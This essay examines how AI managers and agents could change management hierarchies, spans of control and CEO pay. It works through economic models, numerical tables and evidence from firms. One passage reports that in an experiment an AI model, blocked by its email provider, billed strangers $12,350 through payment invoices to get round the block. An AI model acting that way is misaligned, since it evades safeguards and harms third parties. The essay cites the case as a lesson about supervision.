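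Suh suggests that this could explain why the top earners' share of American income fell in the middle of the twentieth century and rose after 1980. Conveyor belts and typewriters were simple machines that helped workers, whereas robot arms and personal computers could do many workers' jobs. The same change might help explain why CEO pay was flat for decades and then rose sharply. Suh's model is also a partial answer to the objection that the trend in pay changed too sharply to have a gradual cause, because in the model steady progress starts to favour managers once machines pass a certain level of ability. But Suh shows only that the model can produce the pattern, and does not estimate when machines reached that level or how much of the rise in top incomes they caused.

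In the third case, firms use AI managers, which are AI systems that do a manager's job and can be copied for the cost of running them. Suh assumes that an AI manager needs less time per question than a human manager. If it needs very little time, a single system can supervise every worker below a certain skill level.

AI managers generally raise workers' pay because they supervise workers too, which increases the demand for workers. The least skilled workers gain most because they previously had the least able managers. More skilled workers gain less because many of the problems they refer to their managers are too hard for the AI manager as well. Most human managers earn less because their workers now cost more. Pay therefore becomes more equal both between workers and managers and among workers.

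Pay becomes less equal among the remaining human managers. The weakest compete with AI managers, and some become workers. The strongest can still solve problems that the AI cannot, and they can now hire former managers, whose need for less help than ordinary workers partly offsets the higher wages the strongest managers have to pay. But as AI managers approach the ability of the best human, fewer humans remain managers, until everyone is a worker.

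This equality applies only to pay for work. An AI manager earns more than a human manager of the same ability because it can supervise more people, and that income goes to its owner. The result also depends on people still having work to do under the AI manager. Suh gives the example of Uber drivers, who follow a route chosen by software but still drive the car. A later version of the model, in Suh's doctoral dissertation, *Labor Market Implications of Technological Change* (2024), leads to the same main conclusions about the three cases. In another chapter, Suh finds that wages eventually collapse if machines can do every task. AI managers can therefore raise workers' pay only as long as other machines do not replace the workers.

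### AI that does the work and AI that only advises

Suh changes what machines can do from one case to the next. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, allow the same AI to do workers' or managers' tasks, and market prices determine how firms use it. In their main model, AI agents are autonomous, meaning they can take on problems themselves as well as advise others. All AI agents have the same ability, and computing power exceeds what people can use in their teams. Some agents therefore work alone, and competition makes an agent's rental price equal to what it produces alone.

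The best managers gain because of this price. Suppose a solved problem is worth 1, workers can solve 80 per cent of problems, and each question takes a fifth of a manager's time, so a manager can direct 25 workers. Without AI, firms compete for workers and pay them more than they could produce alone, say 0.85 per period. A manager who can solve every problem then earns 25 × (1 − 0.85) = 3.75. AI agents with the same ability as the workers cost only 0.8 each, so a manager who uses them instead earns 25 × (1 − 0.8) = 5.

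The next table uses the same method to calculate what managers would earn from supervising AI agents of different abilities.

| Share of problems AI solves | Agents per manager | Pay if the manager solves 95% | Pay if the manager solves 99% | Pay if the manager solves all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 80% | 25 | 3.75 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 90% | 50 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

The best manager's pay does not depend on how good the AI is. A manager always has time for five questions, and one who can answer them all creates a value of 5. Better agents ask fewer questions each, so the manager directs more agents and still gets five questions, but harder ones. When AI solves 90 per cent of problems, a manager who can solve 95 per cent can answer only half of the questions they get. The pay gap between this manager and the best one grows from 0.5 to 2.5, although their abilities have not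 changed.

This works only if AI leaves some problems unsolved. If it could solve everything, an agent would rent for 1, and the best human would have no questions to answer and could earn only 1 by working alone. Someone who could solve nothing would earn 0.8 by taking on problems with an AI's advice. Ide and Talamàs confirm that the most knowledgeable people necessarily lose when AI can solve everything. The sudden drop from 5 to 1 comes from the model's assumptions. Just before the drop, one person would be handling the few hard problems of thousands of agents, which would require enough profitable work to keep all those agents busy. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems it cannot solve.

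The effect on everyone else depends on how able the AI is compared with people before it arrived. If it is about as able as a worker, the best managers switch to supervising AI and some of the better workers become managers. The remaining workers then have less able managers, who keep a smaller share of what the team produces. The least knowledgeable people lose unless the AI is good enough for the managers' smaller share to outweigh their lower ability.

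If the AI is about as able as a manager, some human managers become workers. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can get good advice cheaply from AI. The most knowledgeable also gain, by using AI for routine work. People whose ability matches the AI's always lose, because anyone can rent a perfect substitute for them.

Ide and Talamàs then consider AI that can only advise, because of technical limits or regulation. Some computing power now lies idle, so its price falls to zero. A person who can solve no problems alone, advised by an AI that can solve 90 per cent of them, produces 0.9 and keeps all of it. If the same AI could also work alone, the person would have to pay for the time it spends advising and would earn 0.72.

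People near the top earn less when AI can only advise, because it cannot do their routine work and may compete with them as an adviser. A rule that limited AI to giving advice would therefore make pay more equal but reduce total output.

This distinction could reconcile two kinds of evidence. Ide and Talamàs cite several studies in which AI assistants helped less skilled people most, including Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of customer support staff. But they also cite Berger and colleagues, who found that job advertisements for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while advertisements for executives increased. The assistants gave advice, whereas employers may have expected AI to do the entry-level work itself. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the studies of assistants, since many other things affected hiring in those years. They also measure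 demand for executives, not what firms paid them.

Both models predict that AI that can only supervise or advise helps the least skilled people most, and that AI that does workers' jobs can make the best managers richer. The models differ more on what happens to managers when AI becomes as capable as they are. In Suh's third case, most human managers lose because the machines compete with them for workers. In Ide and Talamàs's main model, the same AI can also do workers' jobs, so the best managers have plenty of cheap agents to supervise.

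### A lower limit on managers' time

In these models, a manager's team can grow without limit as AI agents improve or as each question takes less time. Real managers may have some duties for each worker that no tool can shorten. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, adds this to a model in which AI reduces the share of a manager's time that each worker takes up. That share is

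c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

where c₀ is the share without AI, K is the amount of AI the firm uses, and γ (here unrelated to the γ in the CEO pay formula) measures how quickly AI saves time. The floor, f, is the time that remains however much AI the firm has. Farach attributes it to consequential decisions that the firm cannot cheaply try out first. A newspaper, for example, could leave its routine articles to AI but would still need an editor to judge whether a disputed one should appear.

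The span of control is 1/c, so it cannot exceed 1/f, where f is the floor on c. The table starts from c = 0.1, which is the value when workers solve half of their problems and each question takes a fifth of the manager's time. It sets γ to 1 and compares a floor of 0.02 with no floor.

| Amount of AI (K) | Time per worker with the floor | Span with the floor | Span without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
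| 0 | 0.100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 17 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 25 | 40 |
| 7 | 0.030 | 33 | 80 |
| 15 | 0.025 | 40 | 160 |
| 79 | 0.021 | 48 | 800 |
| No limit | 0.020 | 50 | No limit |

At first the floor makes little difference, so early data on spans would not show whether one exists. In the long run it determines how many managers firms need, because without a floor the number would keep falling towards zero. By Farach's approximation, a firm with 10,000 workers needs about 1,100 managers when each can direct ten people and about 200 when each can direct 50.

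The floor also affects differences in managers' pay. Farach assumes that each manager receives a fixed share of the team's output, which rises less than proportionally with the span. If one manager's floor is 0.02 and another's is 0.04, the first can eventually direct twice as many people and, with Farach's illustrative numbers, earns about 57 per cent more. If everyone has the same floor, all managers eventually have the same span and the same pay. Before then, those who gain most from AI tools temporarily have larger spans and higher pay.

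Even with different floors, pay inequality can temporarily exceed its long-run level. In one simulation, the Gini coefficient of managers' pay (which is 0 when everyone earns the same) rises from 0 to 0.279 before falling towards 0.228. A widening pay gap soon after firms adopt AI would therefore not prove that the gap will last. These results depend on a fixed group of managers and a fixed rule for sharing output. Firms in the model don't bid for each other's managers, so the results cover how AI changes a manager's reach but not how competition would then change top pay.

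Farach states that the floors are "imposed, not measured". Farach's best evidence for them is a test by Pan and colleagues of AI models' judgment at decision points in software and research projects. The models chose correctly 62.3 per cent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but 21.0 per cent when finding out would take much more work. Pan and colleagues did not report how well people judged the same decisions in advance, and training improved the models' scores. The test is therefore evidence that some decisions are hard for AI, but not that they will remain hard or that a manager would do better.

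*AI Automates Routine Management and Raises the Value of Leadership* (Jourdan, 2026) supports a similar division of managers' work, based on 45 interviews with executives and AI specialists and on seven AI systems' ratings of management tasks. Monitoring, scheduling and compliance seemed easiest to automate, while building trust, handling conflict and taking responsibility seemed hardest. In one shipping company, AI reschedules vessels while people decide which trade-offs are acceptable. Jourdan calls the results exploratory, and newer AI systems have since surpassed the ones that rated the tasks. Responsibility may be a more lasting limit than judgment, because a firm may want a person to answer for a decision even when AI would make it better. But responsibility limits the size of a manager's team only if each extra worker adds to the time it takes, which a fixed duty such as one weekly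 report to the board would not do.

### What has happened to layers and spans

Firms were changing their hierarchies before the current generation of AI. In their study of American and European firms, Bloom and colleagues found that earlier software that gave employees information was associated with wider spans of control. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* followed 3,017 listed American firms from 2010 to 2019. Firms that adopted software for organising shared work reduced their managerial intensity, a measure of how much they rely on managers, by 3 per cent compared with firms that did not.

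In *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) found a larger change in the same direction among firms that invested early in AI. The share of junior employees at these firms rose, while the shares in middle management and senior roles fell. The firms also hired more highly educated people, who can solve more problems themselves and so need fewer managers. This makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from AI doing managers' work.

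Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, measured management layers at 3,128 listed American firms between 2016 and 2023. They used online résumés to track moves between jobs. They treated a move as a promotion if employees usually went in that direction and seldom back, and they grouped jobs of similar rank into layers. The average firm had about ten layers.

Ewens and Giroud tested the effect of AI by comparing each firm with itself over time, using the share of its job advertisements that listed AI skills. Only 1,491 firms had the necessary data. A rise of 10 percentage points in that share went with about 6 per cent fewer layers, or roughly half a layer in a firm with ten. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from 12 per cent fewer layers to slightly more. They acknowledge that the test has little statistical power, because the number of layers in a firm changes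 little from year to year.

Their layers also differ from those in the theory. A firm of 7,500 employees, about the average in their data, would need only four levels of reporting if every manager directed ten people. Their ten layers are probably closer to steps on a career ladder, and a firm could remove one without giving any manager a larger team. Advertisements for AI skills mostly identify firms that were building or adapting AI themselves. They may be poor evidence about firms that simply bought AI agents, which hardly existed by 2023, when the data end.

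More recently, Gallup found that the average American manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50 per cent more than in 2013. The 2013 figure was therefore about eight, and more than two thirds of the increase had happened by 2024. AI may have contributed to the latest rise, but it cannot explain the whole trend.

Most managers still have small teams. Allwork.Space (2026) reports that the median team has five or six people and that the average rose because of growth in very large teams. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports from the same Gallup data that 66 per cent of managers oversee fewer than ten people and 13 per cent oversee 25 or more. This pattern would fit Farach's model if a few managers can use AI far better than others. It would also appear if some companies gave dismissed managers'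 teams to the managers who remained.

Companies have been cutting management jobs. In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry, cited in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (Goldman, 2026), about 41 per cent of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the previous year. Allwork.Space reports that layoffs have hit middle managers disproportionately. According to Fortune (2026), a new AI engineering team at Meta was to have 50 employees per manager, twice the usual upper limit. The planned ratio happens to match the limit in the worked example, but one team's plan is not evidence of a floor.

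Larger teams do not prove that managers have become more productive. If each worker takes up 0.1 of a manager's available time, a manager with 12 direct reports would need 120 per cent of it. Unless AI has reduced the time each worker needs, some questions go unanswered or workers have to solve more problems alone. André Spicer, dean of Bayes Business School in London, told Fortune that Meta's experiment would "end in tragedy". A better test would compare the time managers spend on each worker before and after a firm adopts AI, and check whether the team performs as well as before. The number of workers per manager might also fall before it rises, as in a model by Xu and colleagues that Farach cites, so an early fall would not disprove the theory either.

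None of these surveys shows whether managers with larger teams earn more, which is the evidence most needed for the theory of top pay. Ewens and Giroud do have figures for CEOs' salaries and bonuses, which were about 29 per cent higher at firms with twice as many layers as others in the same industry and broad size group. This doesn't mean that removing layers lowers CEO pay, because firms with more layers also tend to have more employees, even within a size group, and running a larger firm pays more. If AI lets the same firm operate with fewer managers, its CEO may direct as much capital as before, and the comparison between firms cannot show what a board would then pay.

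## What an AI manager does to pay in the market for CEOs

The dual scaling equation can predict what boards would pay under given assumptions about AI. Gabaix and Landier did not use it that way, so the results below are new calculations with their 2004 figures. In those figures, the 250th largest firm is worth $25 billion, and pay is inversely proportional to the cube root of rank, falling from $52.5 million for CEO number 1 to $8.34 million for CEO number 250.

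### Changing one thing at a time

AI could make firms more valuable, make managers more alike, or take over some of the CEO's decisions. Each change would multiply CEO pay by the same factor at every large firm.

| Change | Effect on pay | Example | Pay of CEO number 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $8.3 million |
| Every firm grows by a factor λ | × λ | Firms triple in value | $25.0 million |
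| AI advice shrinks every talent gap to a fraction δ (delta) | × δ | Gaps halve | $4.2 million |
| Only a share s of the CEO's impact still depends on the human | × s | A quarter remains | $2.1 million |
| All three | × λ × δ × s | All of the above | $3.1 million |

If AI advice helped all CEOs equally, the gaps between them would stay the same, and so would their pay. The advice would lower pay only if it helped weaker CEOs more, as AI assistants did for less skilled workers in the studies that Ide and Talamàs cite. If it helped the best CEOs most, δ would be above 1 and pay would rise.

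The share s of a CEO's impact that stays human falls when software takes over decisions and makes them equally well whoever the CEO is. Firms must then grow by a factor of 1/s for CEO pay to stay the same. For example, if a quarter of the impact stays human, they must grow fourfold. A fall in s lowers C in the formula, while a fall in δ acts on B, and we cannot distinguish the two effects using pay data.

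All this assumes that γ is 1. Pay since 2011 suggests a lower value, perhaps around one half. If γ is one half, pay rises only with the square root of firm size, and firms would have to grow 16-fold rather than fourfold to make up for a fall in s to a quarter of its value.

AI might also make firm sizes more unequal. If α rises from 1 to 1.2, CEO number 1 earns 19 times as much as CEO number 250, up from 6.3 times. Suppose the 250th firm is still worth $25 billion. The largest firm is then worth about $19 trillion, three times as much as before, and its CEO's pay rises to about $99 million. The pay of CEO number 250 falls to $5.2 million, because the firms ranked below 250 are smaller than before and their bids help set the pay of every CEO above them. Only the top 23 CEOs earn more than before.

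### An AI as good as the 250th CEO

An AI manager would give boards an alternative to hiring a person, which none of these changes does. Suppose it is as good as the 250th-best CEO, costs almost nothing to run and leaves firm sizes unchanged. The 250th-largest firm and all smaller ones would use it, because it is almost free and at least as good as their own CEOs.

A larger firm would still gain from a better human. Its CEO used to earn as much as number 250 plus all the steps in pay from there up. The steps depend on talent gaps and firm sizes above rank 250, which have not changed, but they now start from zero:

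new pay = w(n) − w(250)

Every CEO above rank 250 therefore loses the same sum, $8.34 million. The last column shows how much all firms would have to grow to restore each CEO's pay.

| CEO's rank | Pay before | Pay after | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $52.5 million | $44.2 million | 1.19 times |
| 10 | $24.4 million | $16.0 million | 1.5 times |
| 50 | $14.3 million | $5.9 million | 2.4 times |
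| 100 | $11.3 million | $3.0 million | 3.8 times |
| 200 | $9.0 million | $0.6 million | 14 times |
| 250 | $8.3 million | 0 | No growth is enough |

The top 250 CEOs would together earn about $1.0 billion instead of $3.1 billion, and shareholders would keep the difference. Pay among the remaining CEOs would become more unequal, as it does among the remaining human managers in Suh's model. The top CEO would earn almost 15 times as much as the 100th, up from 4.6 times.

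Roberts's law would also no longer hold. Around rank 100, a firm 1 per cent larger than another would pay its CEO about 1.3 per cent more, instead of a third of 1 per cent. If pay starts to rise much more steeply with size among firms that still have human CEOs, that could be a sign that boards have found a cheap alternative.

Nobody would work as a CEO for nothing, so those just above rank 250 would leave. If each of them could earn $1 million elsewhere, about 186 human CEOs would remain. Those who stayed would each lose $8.2 million, slightly less than before, because firms would have fewer humans to choose from.

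If only one company sold the AI, that company could charge far more for it than the computing power costs. At a price of $5 million a year, an AI as good as the CEO ranked 250th would lower the pay of better CEOs by only $3.34 million. The supplier would then get much of what shareholders would otherwise have gained.

As the AI improves, the best humans lose more. CEO number 1 keeps $28.1 million if the AI matches CEO number 10, but only $10.8 million if it matches number 2. Once the AI matches number 1, no board has a reason to pay extra for any human's talent, so the scarcity rent disappears and a CEO earns only what it takes to get a person to do the job.

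In this calibration, CEO number 1 adds only 0.016 per cent more to a firm's value than number 250. An AI as good as number 250 would therefore need to improve only slightly to match the best human, and top CEOs might go on earning $44 million for only a short time. But boards could not observe such a small improvement directly, so they might take years to act on it. And if the gaps between the best managers are as large as the studies of sudden deaths suggest, the top CEOs would keep their lead for longer.

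### When the remaining tasks matter more

Automating part of a job can also make the rest of it more valuable. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply together, so that one badly done task spoils the others. A worker who no longer does some of the tasks can spend more time on the rest. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who does less scheduling and so can prepare better for a difficult negotiation.

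Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A worker of ability a divides H hours equally among m tasks, and the quality of each task is ability times hours. Output is

(a × H/m)^m

If AI takes over k of the tasks and does them with quality q, output becomes

q^k × (a × H/(m − k))^(m−k)

Suppose a worker has ten tasks and AI takes over five, so the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five. If AI does its tasks as well as the worker did, output rises by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. Even if AI does them only half as well, output does not fall.

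CEO pay depends on how much more a better CEO produces, and the model implies an answer even though it is not about CEOs. Ability enters the formula once for each task the human still does, so a CEO who is 1 per cent more able produces about 10 per cent more when doing all ten tasks and about 5 per cent more when doing five. So s falls to one half but applies to a much larger output, and the value of a slightly better CEO changes by one half times the factor by which output grows.

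| Tasks done by AI, out of ten | Output | Value of a slightly better CEO | The same, if extra time helps less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 25 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that AI does each task as well as the CEO did before. In the first two columns of results, doubling the time the CEO spends on a task doubles the quality of the work. In the last column, quality rises only with the square root of time, which is more plausible for someone who already spends days on an important decision.

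These effects are unrealistically large, because a CEO with more free time cannot multiply a company's output by 32. Rival firms would use the same AI, and competition would lower prices. Imas points out that higher productivity helps workers only if customers buy enough more at the lower price. For CEOs, this would show up in the value of their firms. The pattern is more believable than the numbers. A better CEO becomes more valuable until AI does about half of the tasks, then less valuable, and the value drops to zero when AI takes over the last task. Rising CEO pay in the first years of automation would therefore be weak evidence about pay in later years.

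The table also assumes that no AI can do the whole job. Gans warns that once full automation becomes credible, its effect on wages is harder to predict, because workers contribute more but the firm also has a better alternative to hiring them. For CEOs, that alternative would be the AI manager, and a CEO could earn only the value they add beyond what the AI would.

CEO pay also depends on which tasks AI leaves to the CEO. Gans describes work by Autor and Thompson, who find that wages can rise when software removes the routine part of a job, because fewer people are qualified to do the rest. When it removes the expert part, more people can do the job and wages fall. If AI took over strategy and left CEOs with ceremonies and staff meetings, thousands of people might do the remaining job about equally well. The talent gaps, and the pay that depends on them, would shrink even if the job were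 still full-time.

Firms may also hand AI some tasks that people do better. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps and find that it can be cheapest to let AI do several neighbouring steps in a row, including some at which humans have the advantage. Consistent with this, AI in their data more often does a step when it also does the neighbouring ones. For the same reason, a CEO might lose the task of reviewing a budget if AI makes the forecast before it and the spending plan after it, even if the CEO does the review better.

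According to Imas, firms have most to gain from automating the last task in a job, because only then can they stop paying the worker. This incentive is weak at the largest companies. The CEO of the 250th-largest firm earns 0.03 per cent of its value, so a free AI that lowered that value by 0.04 per cent would cost shareholders more than it saved. Pay is less than 0.001 per cent of value at the largest firm, 0.08 per cent at the 1,000th, and far more at small companies. Companies that appoint an AI to save money are therefore likely to be small, and the largest will probably wait until they think an AI is better than their CEO.

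### Expertise that firms can copy

The discussion so far assumes that AI changes the CEO's job but not the firm. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) lets firms change too. In its model, people and AI agents have task skills, such as coding, and a separate ability to coordinate. Better task skills raise output per worker at every firm size, while better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims cancel the gains from growth.

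The main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 for both, but they score 0.97 for coordination, compared with 0.75 for everyone else. A firm needs both coding and writing, so mixed teams are much more productive than teams of one kind. Before AI arrives, the 14 people form two firms of seven, each with one coordinator. Pay is measured in multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI, and everyone could earn 0.25 outside these firms.

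| | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI about as able as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI with superhuman task skills but ordinary coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

An AI that is only average lowers the coordinators' pay by 46 per cent and the specialists' by 30 per cent, even though all fourteen people keep their jobs and their teams are still better than teams of AI. Firms can run any number of copies of the AI, so output grows until its price falls to the cost of producing it with AI. People were well paid partly because they couldn't be copied. Imas and colleagues say that copying removes such rents, and the AI manager also removes them in the market for CEOs.

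They also derive a rule for pay at firms that use both people and AI. A person earns the cost of one AI copy, plus the value to that firm of the person's advantages over the AI, minus the cost of any disadvantages. Someone exactly as able as the AI therefore earns what one copy costs. The calculation for CEOs is a special case in which the AI costs nothing and the only advantage is talent.

When AI's task skills become superhuman, coordinators lose less pay than specialists and end up earning more than they do. Coordinators now work with AI agents, and better coordination is worth more when the agents are more productive. This supports the idea that management is safer than technical work, but only relatively, since coordinators still lose 80 per cent of their original pay.

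The results for firm size matter more for CEOs. In the example, a firm is most productive per worker at a size of

1.75 / (1 − average coordination) − 1

The best size is six when the average is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. Above 1, the best size has no limit, and a single AI firm supplies almost all of a large market. The formula doesn't include task skills, so the best size of an AI firm stays at about seven if the AI gets better only at coding or writing.

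The growth that would make up for a falling s may therefore not be independent of the fall. In the dual scaling equation, firms can triple in size while human managers stay as important as before. But in this model, very large firms appear once AI coordinates well enough, and some human coordinators then lose their jobs while all the coders and writers keep theirs. If AI is also superhuman at the tasks, all the coordinators lose their jobs. Managers may gain first, as in another of the paper's examples, where growing firms raise a human coordinator's pay for a while before further progress in AI lowers it.

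The change could also be sudden. In a version with a higher outside wage, AI coordination improves steadily, but human firms are unaffected until it reaches about 0.85. Production by AI alone then becomes cheaper, human-only firms disappear, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero.

These coordinators are not much like CEOs. The two are identical, so neither can earn more by being slightly better. A firm's coordination is also the average over everyone in it, which leaves little room for one exceptional person at the top. In a later version of the model, the value of a coordination advantage rises with output per worker and with the logarithm of firm size. If output per worker stays the same, growth from 1,000 to 8,000 workers raises that value by only 30 per cent. In Gabaix and Landier's model, eight times the size makes talent eight times as valuable. The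 coordination model measures firm size by the number of people and AI copies, so a company could become far more valuable without getting larger by that measure.

Imas and colleagues call their scenarios outcomes of the model, not forecasts. They think AI agents still coordinate poorly, and cite estimates by Ord in which doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. Those estimates leave out the time saved by working in parallel, which may be the main reason to use many agents. They also cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who in September 2026 attributed less than a tenth of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents. If they are right, AI has so far affected managers mostly through its skill at individual tasks, and has not yet begun to replace coordinators.

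### What could keep a person in the post

Company law is one obstacle to an AI CEO. Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest American companies, allows only natural persons to be directors. A CEO does not have to be a director, but the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the CEO of a listed American company to personally certify its financial reports. A CEO who knowingly certifies false reports can go to prison, a penalty that cannot apply to an AI.

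Such rules protect the CEO's job much better than the CEO's pay. Suppose an AI makes all the decisions and the law requires a human to sign for them. Any competent person could sign, so boards would not compete for the best one. They would pay the signatory enough to make it worth giving up another job and accepting the legal risk, perhaps $3 million. Pay might still rise with firm size if the legal risk did, but CEO number 1 would no longer earn the extra $44 million for being better than the AI.

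Responsibility is worth more if people differ in how well they exercise it. A CEO who has to answer for an AI's decisions must know when to overrule it, and some will be better at this than others. If a fifth of a CEO's impact came from such judgments, pay would be a fifth of its old level, or $10.5 million for CEO number 1 and $1.7 million for number 250. Firms would have to grow fivefold to bring pay back to its old level. Farach's floor on managers' time is a related idea, but it limits how many people one manager can direct and doesn't address differences in ability between managers.

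In a 2026 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Paul Davies argues that shareholders will still need a human intermediary to look after their interests. He also argues that people have to choose a company's goals before any AI can pursue them, such as whether to sell luxury or mass-market goods and whether to aim for quick or lasting profits. Davies thinks AI will make skills more equal and so narrow pay differences, but he expects top bosses to persuade everyone that they still deserve a lot. The heads of the six largest American banks together earned nearly $260 million for 2025.

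The need for someone to set goals protects CEOs less than it seems to. A founder who controls a company can choose its goals and leave the rest to an AI. In a company with thousands of small shareholders, the board could do the same. Companies also rarely have to choose between luxury and mass-market goods, and Davies gives no evidence that an AI would choose badly.

The need for supervision is the better argument, because owners need to know whether an AI is doing what they want. Boards pay human CEOs in shares to motivate them, but shares would not motivate an AI, and it may follow its instructions in ways the owners would not have approved. If copies of the same AI ran hundreds of companies, one flaw could harm all of them at once.

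Finally, CEOs may keep their jobs because they influence the board. If Bebchuk and Fried are right, directors who depend on the CEO will be slow to appoint a cheaper replacement of any kind. Human CEOs would then last longest, and keep the most pay, at firms with weak boards. If CEOs instead keep their jobs because of legal responsibility, they should last just as long at well-governed firms.

### AI agents in charge of real businesses

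Companies and researchers have begun to let AI agents run small businesses with real money, and nearly all of the businesses have lost money so far. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal 2026) reports that three leading models in the benchmark each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours without human help. The models had bank accounts, websites and email, and could create further agents. They could not send unsolicited sales messages, and had to offer something that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

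| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

Astra won without selling anything, and it lost the least money partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model is the best manager, and Claude's eleven sales may be a better sign of ability than Astra's smaller loss.

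An earlier test, described in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), had fewer rules. Each of seven models had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as it could. The models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Most were inactive for more than half the time, and one paused for more than 40 hours. When the email provider blocked Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 for sending too many messages, the model got around the block by using the payment company's invoices, billing strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, Qwen considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was legitimate. The researchers stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

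This is a small example of the problem of supervision. The model was told to make money, and it followed that instruction in a way that could have exposed a real company to lawsuits. A human founder might do the same, but would be personally liable.

CEOs usually take over an existing company, so starting one is also an odd test of a CEO. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* is a slightly better test, because the model took over a phone app that already had 61 users. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the experiment had lost $447. The model made some useful changes to the app but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers.

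Two longer experiments gave an AI human employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. The AI manager arranged electricity, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was worse at day-to-day management: it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, bought tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days failed to order bread. By May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000, part of it on setting up.

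At a shop in San Francisco, Claude dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It was slow to act because the staff handbook had dropped out of its working memory, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was still losing money in September. Forgetting explains many of the mistakes in both places, and better memory might fix it quickly but would not necessarily bring in customers.

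None of these tests shows how an AI compares with CEO number 250, because they lasted from a day to a few months and included no human managers for comparison. Few people could build a profitable company in 77 hours with $1,000 either. A firm worth $25 billion already has customers, and its thousands of employees would notice an order for too many gloves. But its CEO's mistakes can cost billions, and the invoices sent to strangers suggest that an AI could make mistakes that few human CEOs would.

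An AI manager would be easier to evaluate than a human one in one respect, because a company could test copies of it in many places at once. A retail chain could put the same AI in charge of a hundred randomly chosen branches, leave people in charge of another hundred, and compare profits after a year. The result would apply to branch managers first, but if the AI did better, boards would have a reason to try it in larger divisions, where the differences between managers are worth more.

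## Whether other scarce skills are paid like CEOs

Entertainers, traders, surgeons and AI researchers can also earn far more than colleagues who are only slightly less able. If the superstar effect explains part of what CEOs earn, it should also appear in other markets that meet these three conditions:

- Better work is worth more the further it reaches, whether to more people, more capital or richer customers.
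- Several weaker people cannot add up to one better person.
- Nobody can copy the skill.

Copying a skill is different from copying what it produces. A recording copies a singer's performance, and each copy adds to the singer's audience. Software that sang equally well would copy the skill itself, so anyone could use it without hiring the singer.

The table applies the conditions about reach and about weaker people to several kinds of work.

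| Work | What extends its reach | Why weaker people do not add up |
|---|---|---|
| Running a firm | A larger firm | A firm has one top post |
| Entertaining | A larger audience | Two dull shows do not make a good one |
| Trading | More capital | Splitting the money between two weaker traders does not raise the return |
| Surgery | Richer patients | Two poor surgeons cannot replace a good one |
| AI research | More computing power | Every badly chosen experiment uses some of it up |

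### Television and entertainers

Rosen's argument implies that a technology that enlarges audiences should raise pay most for the top performers and take work away from lesser ones. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, tested this with the arrival of television in the United States. Successful entertainers had performed to a few hundred people at a time, and television audiences were at least ten times as large.

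Early television stations could not record shows and had no good way to relay them over long distances, so they filmed live near their transmitters. Each new station gave local entertainers a much larger audience. Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets, and compared changes in areas that gained a station with changes elsewhere.

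| Position in the national pay distribution | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers there |
|---|---|
| Top 1% | Roughly doubled |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Rose by about half, but not distinguishable from no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | Rose slightly |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell |
| Bottom quarter | Rose |

Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent in areas that could receive a television signal.

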